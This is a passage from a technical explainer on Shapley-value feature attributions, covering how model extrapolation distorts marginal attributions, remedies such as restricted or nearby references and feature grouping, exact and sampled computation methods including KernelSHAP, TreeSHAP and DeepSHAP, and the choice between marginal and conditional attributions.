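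Someone who controls a model can also use its off-data behavior to make its attributions misleading.

### Attributions that depend on how a model extrapolates

Nobody has to intend this for it to affect an explanation. Different types of model extrapolate differently, and Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, works out the consequences for a line with a bend in it. Feature 1 has a standard normal distribution, and feature 2 is 1 when feature 1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The model is

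$$f(x_1, x_2) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_{12} x_1 x_2$$

so the slope is $\beta_1$ for negative $x_1$ and $\beta_1 + \beta_{12}$ for positive $x_1$. A negative $x_1$ with $x_2 = 1$ is impossible, and so is a positive $x_1$ with $x_2 = 0$, but the marginal method uses both combinations.

A regression that fits this formula extends both lines straight into the impossible regions. A decision tree that splits first on feature 2 and then on feature 1 extends them horizontally instead, because a tree returns a constant beyond its last split. A third model could find the bend from feature 1 alone and ignore feature 2. With $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_{12} = 2$, all three return −2 for the input (−2, 0), and all three have an average output of about 0.80. Rozenfeld's formulas then give these marginal attributions:

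| Model outside the data | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines continue straight | −3.40 | 0.60 |
| Lines continue horizontally | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| Feature 2 ignored | −2.80 | 0 |

Even the sign of feature 2's attribution depends on the type of model. The conditional attributions are −2.00 and −0.80 in all three cases.

Rozenfeld also objects to the form of the marginal attributions. For the regression, feature 2's attribution at negative $x_1$ contains the term $-\beta_{12}x_1/4$, although $\beta_{12}$ doesn't affect the model's outputs on real data there. The term grows without limit as $x_1$ moves further from zero, even though feature 2 stays at 0. Small changes in noisy data could also lead a tree to split on feature 2 later or not at all, so retraining can change the attributions while barely changing the model's accuracy.

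### Evidence from trained models

The best-known experiments test permutation importance, which creates the same kind of mixed inputs by shuffling. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) simulated 2,000 records with ten features and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks.

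The researchers then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks now ranked these two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9, which had a weight of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct ranking. They extrapolated well because the true relationship was linear, so this doesn't show that linear models are safe in general. More data removed the error at weak correlations but only reduced it at strong ones.

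A smaller simulation explains the forests' mistake. The outcome depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 was strongly correlated with it. Where there were data, the forests' predictions did not depend on feature 2. But no training records were near inputs with a high value of feature 1 and a low value of feature 2. For these inputs, each tree used records either from the corner where both features were high or from the corner where both were low, depending on where its splits fell. The average over many trees therefore changed with feature 2. Neural networks' outputs outside the data instead varied widely from one trained network to the next.

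The permutation scores were in a sense accurate about these models, since the forests did respond to feature 2 at such inputs. But most users of feature importance want to know about the relationship the models were supposed to have learned, and the scores were wrong about that.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found a more extreme case with SHAP. They trained several models on 506 housing records from the Boston area, with prices in thousands of dollars. The most accurate model, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, had an $R^2$ of about 0.92 on test data. For one house, it predicted a price of 6.0 when the actual price was 8.8, but SHAP gave the property tax rate an attribution of 448. The model had predicted prices as low as −1,000 for some of the mixed inputs used to compute that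 attribution.

Neither of the usual checks would have revealed the problem. The model predicted real houses well, and the attributions still added up because large negative attributions to other features offset the 448, as −2.5 offsets 3 in the two-point example. The neural network and random forest were less accurate on the test data but suffered much less from extrapolation overall. Products of features can grow very large when the features take mismatched values, whereas a forest's output always stays within the range of its training outcomes.

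It is still unclear how much off-data inputs distort attributions in scientific models. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-equation model of convection. The system's states lie in a thin, butterfly-shaped region, so replacing one of the three coordinates usually produces a state the system never visits. The straight line that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the input can also leave this region.

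Because the equations are known, the researchers could also compute Integrated Gradients directly from them. The network's Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agreed closely with this reference. This suggests the network extrapolated fairly well, but it had only three inputs, and the study did not isolate the effect of off-data states. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the size of the distortion in realistic weather and climate models is still unknown, although early experiments on synthetic data suggest it is significant.

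### Restricting the references to likely inputs

Estimating the conditional expectation avoids off-data inputs, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. Other remedies stay closer to the marginal method, but each gives up something:

| Remedy | Attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output | A feature the model ignores gets zero | Models that agree on the data get the same attributions |
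|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict to likely inputs | With the average over likely inputs | No | If they agree on all likely inputs |
| Use nearby references | With the average over nearby inputs | Yes | No |
| Group correlated features | Yes | Only if the model ignores its whole group | If the groups are independent |
| Constrain the model | Yes | Yes | No |

The first of these is ManifoldShap, by Taufiq and colleagues. The analyst chooses a region $Z$ of realistic inputs, draws replacements as in the marginal method and discards every mixed input outside $Z$. When overwriting some features leaves the others alone, the value function is

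$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\, \mathbf{1}\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\} \right]}{\Pr\left( (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z \right)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds up the outputs for realistic inputs only, and the denominator turns the sum into an average. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their coalition values also differ by at most $\delta$, whatever the models do elsewhere.

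In the two-point example, $Z$ contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each feature gets 0.25 in all four models. One of these models, $x_1$, doesn't use feature 2, so the method violates the irrelevant-feature property. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the property holds if $Z$ is a box, meaning it limits each feature separately. But a box that contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the guarantee doesn't cover regions that exclude such mismatched combinations. Taufiq and colleagues argue that if the model's behavior matters only inside $Z$, giving zero to an unused feature could itself be misleading, because another model with the same outputs inside $Z$ might use it.

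ManifoldShap still differs from the conditional expectation, because within $Z$ it weights the replacements without regard to the kept values. In one simulation, features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.85, and the model returned feature 1 and ignored feature 2. The region $Z$ covered 99.9% of the data. ManifoldShap gave feature 2 the larger attribution for 4% of the inputs, compared with more than 30% for the conditional method and none for the marginal method.

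A larger region brings the attributions closer to the marginal ones but includes more doubtful inputs. A small change in the cutoff can change the attributions abruptly. Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a probability of 0.45, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a probability of 0.05, and the model is $x_1$. If $Z$ includes every input with a probability above 0.04, the attributions at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0. With a cutoff of 0.06, both are 0.25. The conditional attributions, which need no cutoff, are 0.3 and 0.2.

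The main difficulty is finding $Z$. The analyst can train a classifier to recognize unrealistic inputs or estimate how densely the data fill each region. Density estimation requires far more data as the number of features grows. With kernel density estimation, a standard method, halving the mean squared error takes roughly 3 times as much data for 2 features and 64 times as much for 20. When features are strongly correlated, more inputs are discarded, so the analyst also has to draw more replacements to have enough outputs to average.

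A related method, Joint Baseline Shapley, avoids a sharp cutoff by multiplying each output by the probability density $p$ of the input. With a baseline $r$, its value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

Multiplying the model's output by the data density makes off-data inputs count for almost nothing, but the attributions then explain that product instead of the output. Taufiq and colleagues show how this can fail, using two independent standard normal features and the model $e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model's output, so the product depends only on feature 2. Feature 1 gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses.

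### Nearby references

Another option is to keep the marginal method but use only references that resemble the explained input. With a radius $h$, the value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, R_{\bar S}) \;\middle|\; \lVert R - x \rVert \leq h \right]$$

A mixed input differs from $x$ only in the replaced features, so it is never further from $x$ than the reference is. Every coalition uses the same references, so Merrick and Taly's averaging theorem applies, and a feature the model ignores gets zero attribution. The mixed inputs can still be unrealistic if the data form a very thin curve or surface, but they can't be far from a real input.

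In exchange, the analyst loses the comparison with the overall average. In the two-point example, a small radius around (1, 1) leaves (1, 1) as its own only reference, and every attribution is zero. More generally, for a smooth model and a small radius, the attribution is approximately the gradient times the feature's distance from its local average:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\left( x_i - \mathbb{E}[R_i] \right)$$

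Higgs and colleagues found that Shapley values in the Lorenz-63 system had much the same pattern as gradients when they drew references only from real states within a fixed radius. Such attributions show how the forecast responds to small, realistic changes, not why it differs from a typical forecast.

When each input has its own references, attributions for different inputs also become hard to compare. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x$ and the data form two clusters, one spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 10 to 11. If the references are the explained input's own cluster, $x = 1$ gets an attribution of 0.5 and $x = 10$ gets −0.5. Raising the feature from 1 to 10 raises the output by 9 but lowers the attribution, so monotonicity no longer holds.

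Rozenfeld proposes a version that chooses references by group instead of distance. In the bent-line model, the references for a negative $x_1$ are the other inputs with negative $x_1$. The model's average output on these references is −0.80, so at (−2, 0) feature 1 gets −1.20, however the model extrapolates. Feature 2 gets zero because it has the same value throughout the group.

To compare the output with the overall average of 0.80 again, the analyst has to assign the remaining −1.60 to one of the features, and Rozenfeld uses causal knowledge to choose which. If feature 1 determines feature 2, feature 1 gets it, for a total of −2.80. If feature 2 determines the sign of feature 1, feature 2 gets it. In this example, the results match the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues and don't require estimating conditional expectations, but like those values, they violate the symmetry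 axiom.

Rozenfeld applied this to about 680,000 French car insurance records. The model predicted drivers' claim frequency from features including age and bonus-malus, a score that starts at 100 and falls as a driver builds a good record. Drivers over 35 mostly have scores near 50, while drivers aged 18 to 23 mostly have scores near 100. The ordinary method would often pair a very young driver's age with a score of 50, a combination with few training records. With references of the same age, the attributions for bonus-malus changed substantially, while those for most other features barely moved.

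The new attributions showed that a given score tended to raise predicted claims more for an older driver than for a younger one, an interaction that was mostly hidden in the ordinary attributions. This makes sense because a score of 100 is normal at age 20 but a bad sign at 60. Age got no attribution until Rozenfeld added back the differences between the age groups' averages, assuming that age affects the score and not the reverse.

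### Grouping correlated features

If two features always move together, the analyst can treat them as one player and either keep both or replace both. With the features divided into groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$, the value of keeping the groups listed in $T$ is

$$w(T) = v\Big( \bigcup_{j \in T} G_j \Big)$$

and each group's attribution is its Shapley value for $w$. In the two-point example, the single group gets 0.5 in all four models, and the calculation never uses (1, 0) or (0, 1). There are also fewer coalitions to compute, since $m$ groups have $2^m$ instead of $2^n$.

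Higgs and colleagues recommend grouping for strongly correlated weather data, where a group might be a whole weather front instead of separate points on a map. Grouping does not divide credit among the features in a group. This could be a serious problem in a discrimination audit, because an auditor who groups race with postcode cannot tell which of them the model uses.

Grouping can also change the attributions of features outside the group. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0), each feature gets 1/3. If features 2 and 3 form a group, the two players get 1/2 each, so feature 1 gains credit although the model has not changed. Conditional attributions have the same problem, as the duplicated feature in the previous section showed. The analyst also needs a rule for how much correlation justifies a group. If most features are at least moderately correlated, a low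 threshold can put nearly all of them in one group, and the attributions then explain little.

When one feature is calculated from others, it is better to treat the calculation as part of the model. For the product feature $x_3 = x_1 x_2$, the analyst can explain $g(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1, x_2, x_1 x_2)$. Every mixed input then satisfies the equation, and all combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are realistic because the two features are independent. However, $x_3$ no longer gets its own attribution.

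### Constraining the model

The remedies so far change the explanation. A developer can instead limit what the model does outside the data, for example by requiring that its output never fall as a feature rises:

$$f(x) \leq f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x_i \leq x'_i \text{ for every } i$$

In the two-point example, this constraint forces the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) to lie between 0 and 1, so by the formula for that example, each attribution must lie between 0 and 0.5. This rules out the fourth model, whose attributions are 3 and −2.5, but not the other three, so the attributions still depend partly on off-data behavior. The constraint also reduces accuracy if the true relationship rises in some places and falls in others.

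A simple form isn't enough by itself, as the Boston regression shows. An additive model, which sums separate functions of the features, at least can't produce extreme outputs through interactions. Hooker and Mentch suggest fitting such a model to the original model's outputs on real data and interpreting it in place of the original. It minimizes

$$\sum_k \left( f(x^k) - g_0 - g_1(x_1^k) - \dots - g_n(x_n^k) \right)^2$$

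where $x^k$ is the $k$-th record. The explanation then leaves out any interactions in the original model. And if two features always have equal values, as in the two-point example, the data can't determine how to divide their effect between $g_1$ and $g_2$.

Developers can also drop correlated features before training. A study of monsoon weather that Higgs and colleagues review dropped features until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This removes most of the unrealistic combinations but can lose useful information. Like the other constraints, it requires training a new model, so it can't help an auditor who has to explain the decisions of a model already in use.

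## Computing the attributions

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition, and $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions. A credit model with 30 features has about a billion. With 100 references, computing the marginal attributions for one applicant this way would take more than 100 billion model runs. Linear and additive models have simpler formulas. For other models, analysts either sample the coalitions or use a shortcut that works for one type of model.

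### Sampling orders

A Shapley value is an average over orders, so one can estimate it from a random sample of orders. For the marginal expectation, the steps are:

1. Draw a random reference and a random order of the features.
2. Run the model on the reference.
3. Switch the features to their explained values one at a time, in that order. Run the model after each switch and credit the feature with the change in output.
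4. Repeat with new draws, and average each feature's credits.

Each round takes $n + 1$ runs and gives every feature one credit. The Ljubljana group's method, IME, samples separate orders for each feature, which takes two runs per credit. But this lets it use more runs on features whose credits vary a lot and fewer on those that hardly matter, as Chen and colleagues explain in their survey of algorithms.

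The estimates are correct on average, so their only error is random sampling error. If a feature's credits have standard deviation $s$, their average over $M$ rounds has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{M}$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The credits add up to exactly $f(x) - f(r)$ in every round, even the first, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual attributions are accurate.

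Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. In the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), averaging one order and its reverse gives the exact answer of 1/2 for each feature. The average is also exact for any other model whose features interact only in pairs, because a pair's joint effect goes to whichever feature switches second, and reversing the order gives it to the other one. Interactions among three or more features still leave some error.

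### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the attributions as the coefficients of a regression. It looks for the additive function of the coalition that best fits the coalition values, by minimizing

$$\sum_{S} W(S) \Big( v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2, \qquad W(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match those two values exactly. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

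With these weights, the best fit is exactly the Shapley value. For two features with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, both single-feature coalitions have the same weight, so the task is to minimize

$$(\phi_1 - v(\{1\}))^2 + (\phi_2 - v(\{2\}))^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_1 + \phi_2 = v(\{1,2\})$$

The minimum is where the two errors are equal, $\phi_1 - v(\{1\}) = \phi_2 - v(\{2\})$, which gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[ v(\{1\}) + \big( v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) \big) \Big]$$

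This is the average of what feature 1 adds when it joins first and when it joins second.

A regression over all $2^n$ coalitions would save no work, so KernelSHAP uses a sample:

1. Compute the values of the full and empty coalitions.
2. Draw other coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to $W(S)$.
3. For each one, fill in the missing features from every reference in turn and average the outputs.
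4. Fit the additive function to these averages, with the total fixed at $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The draws all count equally, because the sampling has already applied the weights.

With 2,000 coalitions and 100 references, this takes 200,000 runs. The choice of coalitions and references adds random error to the result. A small sample of coalitions can also cause a slight bias, which disappears as the sample grows. Some versions add regularization, which shrinks small coefficients towards zero. This makes the results less variable but adds its own bias. As with sampled orders, the attributions always add up to the correct total.

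Chen and colleagues compared the sampling methods on gradient-boosted trees, for which they could compute the exact answer. On data sets with 10 and 79 features, KernelSHAP was the most accurate method for a given number of samples when it paired each sampled coalition with its complement. On a data set with 280 features, methods that concentrate their samples on the most variable features did better. To investigate this difference, they added 100 irrelevant features to the smallest data set, which slowed convergence for all the methods but slowed those methods the least. The comparison used a single reference, so it doesn't measure the error from sampling references.

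### An exact method for trees

Decision trees allow an exact calculation without enumerating the coalitions. The SHAP package offers it as Interventional TreeSHAP. The original paper described the algorithm without proving it correct, and Laberge and Pequignot (2022) gave the first detailed proof in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*.

A tree tests one feature at a time, and the results of the tests lead to a leaf, whose value is the output. Take one reference $r$ and one leaf with value $c$, and consider all the inputs that mix features from $x$ and $r$. For each test on the way to the leaf, there are four possibilities:

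- If both $x$ and $r$ pass, the test makes no difference.
- If only $x$ passes, the feature must come from $x$. Call the set of such features $A$.
- If only $r$ passes, the feature must come from $r$. Call the set of such features $B$.
- If neither passes, no mixed input can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.

A leaf also contributes nothing if some feature is in both $A$ and $B$, which can happen when the tree tests it more than once. Otherwise, a mixed input reaches the leaf exactly when all of $A$ and none of $B$ come from $x$. The leaf's part of the value function is therefore

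$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } A \subseteq S \text{ and } B \cap S = \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $A$ have $a$ features and $B$ have $b$, and let the features join in random order. Features outside both sets never change the value, so only the order of the other $a + b$ matters. A feature in $A$ raises the value from 0 to $c$ if it joins after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$. Of the $(a+b)!$ orders, $(a-1)!\,b!$ satisfy this. A feature in $B$ lowers the value from $c$ to 0 if it joins after all of $A$ and before the rest of $B$, which happens in $a!\,(b-1)!$ orders. The attributions from this leaf are therefore

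$$\phi_i = \frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,c \;\text{ for } i \in A, \qquad \phi_i = -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,c \;\text{ for } i \in B$$

For $a = b = 1$, the formulas give $c/2$ for the feature in $A$ and $-c/2$ for the feature in $B$. If the feature in $A$ joins first, it adds $c$, and the feature in $B$ then removes $c$. If the feature in $B$ joins first, the value stays at 0 throughout. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives the same values as the formulas.

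Suppose the moving company uses a tree that scores every woman 10, men who are poor lifters 20, and men who are good lifters 50. The explained input is a man who is a good lifter, and the reference is a woman who is a poor lifter.

| Leaf | Value | $A$ | $B$ | Gender | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 10 | – | Gender | −10 | 0 |
| Man, poor lifter | 20 | Gender | Lifting | 10 | −10 |
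| Man, good lifter | 50 | Gender, lifting | – | 25 | 25 |
| Total | | | | 25 | 15 |

The totals add up to 40, the difference between the two scores. Neither applicant reaches the middle leaf, but one of the mixed inputs does, so the leaf still affects the attributions.

A tree's attributions are the sum over its leaves, and a forest's are the sum or average over its trees. To get marginal attributions, the program repeats this for every reference and averages the results. It can skip the leaves that contribute nothing. When $x$ and $r$ take the same branch at a test, the program follows only that branch. When they take different branches, it follows $x$ if the tested feature is already in $A$ and $r$ if it is already in $B$. It explores both branches only if the feature is in neither set.

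In SHAP's version, the time for each reference is proportional to the size of the trees. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and 1,000 references, the algorithm visits at most about 13 million nodes, however many features the model has. Laberge and Pequignot also extend the method to categories stored as several yes-or-no columns, such as occupation, so that the columns can count as one feature.

### The path-dependent method and SHAP's default

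SHAP's other tree method, path-dependent TreeSHAP, is the shortcut mentioned earlier. Where a tree splits on a missing feature, the method follows both branches and weights each by its number of training records. It needs no references, runs fast and gives the same answer every time, but only roughly estimates the conditional attributions.

It can also depend on the order of the tests in the tree. Suppose 40% of applicants are men who are good lifters, 40% are women who are poor lifters, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The model returns 1 for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. A tree can test gender first and then men's lifting ability, or lifting ability first and then good lifters' gender. Both trees compute the same function, but the path-dependent attributions for a man who is a good lifter are different:

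| Method | Gender | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, gender tested first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, lifting tested first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In the tree that tests gender first, keeping only gender gives 0.8, because four in five men are good lifters. Keeping only lifting ability gives 0.5, because the method sends half the weight to the women's branch. It doesn't account for most good lifters being men, because the tree tests gender before lifting ability.

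SHAP's tree explainer has a documented "auto" setting, which has been the default since version 0.47 (March 2025). With this setting, the software computes marginal attributions if the user supplies reference data and uses the path-dependent method otherwise. Leaving out this optional argument therefore changes which quantity the software computes. The shapiq package uses the path-dependent method unless the user asks for the interventional one.

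### Uncertain leaf values

Both methods treat the leaf values as known, but a leaf's value may come from only a few training records. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, measure how much this matters. For a fixed tree, each attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf values:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell}\, w_\ell$$

where $w_\ell$ is the value of leaf $\ell$. For marginal attributions, $a_{i\ell}$ is the average over references of the fractions derived above.

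The algorithm then adds a few hypothetical records with unknown outcomes to the training data. If 20 of the 60 records in a leaf are positive, one more record could move the leaf's value from 20/60 to anywhere between 20/61 and 21/61. To find the lowest and highest possible attribution, the algorithm places the hypothetical records one at a time, each in the leaf where it has the largest effect.

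In one of their examples, a tree classified a patient as not diabetic. The attributions had a magnitude of 0.137 for glucose and 0.130 for body mass index. With two imaginary records, the intervals were 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135. These overlap, so the data are not enough to tell which feature matters more. Both intervals were clearly above the one for age, which ended at 0.073.

Attributions with wider intervals tended to vary more when the researchers retrained the model on 100 resampled data sets. The average rank correlation was between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees and between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests. The intervals may still be too narrow, because they are computed with the tests in each tree held fixed, and retraining can change those tests.

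### Passing attributions back through a network

Neural networks don't have an exact method like the one for trees. A common shortcut is to divide the output among the units in the last layer, then divide each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the input. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 6 points for a credit score that is 30 higher than the reference's. If 20 of the 30 come from payment history and 10 from account age, payment history receives 4 of the 6 points and account age receives 2.

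In general, let $\psi_j$ be the attribution of unit $j$, let $\Delta_j$ be the difference between its values for $x$ and $r$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the part of that difference due to input $i$. The inputs' attributions are

$$\psi_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\, \frac{\psi_j}{\Delta_j}$$

with zero for any term where $\Delta_j = 0$. Since the parts $c_{ij}$ add up to $\Delta_j$, the total stays the same from layer to layer. An earlier method called DeepLIFT does this for one reference, and DeepSHAP extends it to Shapley-style attributions. The 2017 version of DeepSHAP used the average input as its only reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, average over many references instead, and extend the method to chains that combine networks, trees and linear models.

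Speed comes at the cost of the Shapley value's guarantees. The calculation compares each unit's values for $x$ and $r$ but never runs the whole network on a mixed input, so it can miss interactions. The following example is similar to one in the original Integrated Gradients paper. Two networks take income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, neither of which is ever negative:

$$f = \max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2), \qquad g = \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

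They return the same output for every input. With an income of 5, a debt of 1 and zero for both in the reference, there are 3 points to divide:

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, either network | 3.50 | −0.50 |
| DeepSHAP, network $f$ | 3.75 | −0.75 |
| DeepSHAP, network $g$ | 4.00 | −1.00 |

In $f$, the quantity inside the maximum rises by 4, from −1 to 3, but the output rises by only 3, so DeepSHAP multiplies the contributions of 5 and −1 by 3/4. In $g$, the inner unit applies the threshold first. DeepSHAP also lacks the irrelevant-feature property. A network that computed $g - f$ would always return 0, yet DeepSHAP would attribute 0.25 to income and −0.25 to debt.

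Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested the method on a network that extracts features from handwritten digits and passes them to a set of boosted trees. The method was about ten times faster than the sampling methods. In a test that removed the pixels with the largest attributions, it did about as well as IME and better than KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's maps resembled those of the other methods for only some digits, possibly because of the software's default regularization.

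They also simulated a bank that buys a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. The bank can send each company the attribution for the score it supplied, and the company can divide that attribution among its own features without revealing its model. The bank and both companies must use the same references. These tests show that the attributions are useful, but don't measure how far the attributions are from the exact Shapley values. The authors recommend DeepSHAP for debugging and suggest that high-stakes decisions may need exact methods or interpretable models.

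For a boosted-tree classifier, SHAP may explain the log-odds, a transformed version of the probability. To explain the probability itself, a user must supply references, because the software rescales the attributions separately for each one. The rescaled attributions still add up correctly, but they are no longer exact Shapley values of the probability.

### When exact computation is feasible

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, study which exact attributions a computer can find in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. They allow the data to follow a hidden Markov model, which generates the features one after another from a changing hidden state. Such models can represent independent features and any finite data set. In the table, "hard" means that a polynomial-time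 algorithm would contradict a widely believed conjecture, such as P ≠ NP.

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models and single decision trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that add or average their outputs | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that take a majority vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |
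| Recurrent networks with ReLU units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The marginal and conditional attributions in the first two rows also differ when the distribution is a finite data set. They are equal if the features are independent.

The difference between averaging and voting may be surprising, since the individual trees are the same. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of a list of yes-or-no variables satisfies all $m$ conditions. For each condition, one tree votes yes if the condition holds and an extra feature, the switch, is on. Another $m - 1$ trees always vote no, so a yes majority requires all $m$ conditions to hold and the switch to be on. If the explained input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, the coalitions cover every possible assignment. The switch therefore has a positive attribution exactly when the puzzle has a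 solution. A fast algorithm for computing the attribution would also solve any such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing that.

If a model averages its trees' outputs, each tree's attributions can be computed separately and then combined. This doesn't work for a majority vote, which isn't a sum of the trees' outputs.

These results apply to exact computation in the worst case. A particular network may be easy to explain, and random sampling can estimate the attributions of any model whose outputs are bounded. Marzouk and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well the hard cases can be approximated.

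### How many references to use

An exact tree calculation with 100 references is exact only for those 100. If they are a sample from a larger group, the confidence intervals of Merrick and Taly show how far the result may be from the group's average. The same formula gives the number of references needed for a margin of error of $\varepsilon$:

$$m \approx \left( \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\varepsilon} \right)^2$$

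where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's attribution across references. An analyst can estimate $s_i$ from a first batch of 100. If it is 10 points, a margin of 1 point takes about 384 references and a margin of half a point about 1,537. To find out which of two features matters more, the relevant standard deviation is that of the difference between their attributions.

SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random references for tree models and notes that running time grows in proportion to their number. However, SHAP's standard tool for filling in missing values in tables by default keeps a sample of at most 100 of the references the user supplies. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), since version 0.52, released in May 2026, the software has logged a message when it reduces the data.

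When the analyst samples orders as well, it is usually best to draw a new reference for each order. Suppose there are $m$ references with $k$ orders each, for a total of $K = mk$ rounds. If $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between references and $\sigma_O^2$ the average variance between orders for the same reference, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_O^2}{mk} = \frac{k\,\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_O^2}{K}$$

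For a fixed number of rounds, the error is smallest when $k = 1$, because extra orders for the same reference reduce only the second part of the error. If the comparison group is small enough to use in full, the first part disappears and all the remaining computation can go into sampling orders.

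## Choosing between marginal and conditional attributions

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on whether the reader wants to understand the model or the part of the world it was trained on. They call marginal attributions "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, and conditional attributions "true to the data" because they also reflect correlations between features. They support this argument with two experiments, one on loans and one on genes.

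### Resetting a borrower's features

A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation of the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time, starting from the top. The predicted log-odds of default fell far more when the ranking used marginal attributions than when it used conditional ones.

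This result follows from the design of the test. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so each marginal attribution is the feature's coefficient times its difference from the average, which is also how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average. Setting features to their averages in order of marginal attribution therefore produces the largest available drop at every step, so no other ranking can do better on this test.

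For example, suppose the log-odds are $3x_1 + x_3$ and all features are standard normal. The model ignores feature 2, which has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1, and feature 3 is independent of both. For an applicant at (1, 1, 1), the results are:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Drop after two resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Conditional | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 |

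The second feature reset under the conditional ranking is one that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues explain the marginal method's success in much the same way, so the experiment illustrates their argument but doesn't test it. The experiment is also unrealistic as advice, because the features include age, which nobody can reset, and because a real change to one feature may affect others.

### Finding 40 genes among 1,000

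The other experiment is about finding the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia. To know which genes mattered, they simulated the drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some random noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of its coefficients, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions, once for marginal attributions and once for conditional ones. However far down the rankings they looked, the conditional one included more of the 40 genes.

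When several genes are strongly correlated, Lasso tends to keep one and set the coefficients of the others to zero. If it drops a true gene, that gene's marginal attribution is zero for every patient, while its conditional attribution includes some of the credit for the gene that Lasso kept. But conditional attributions also give credit to genes that merely correlate with a true one. In this simulation the benefit outweighed this drawback, but it may not in other data.

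Changing the model can have a similar effect. Elastic Net, which is more popular than Lasso for this kind of work, also penalizes the squares of the coefficients. Suppose two genes always have the same activity and need a combined coefficient of 1. Lasso's penalty is the same for coefficients of 1 and 0 as for 1/2 and 1/2. But the sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so Elastic Net divides the weight equally between the genes.

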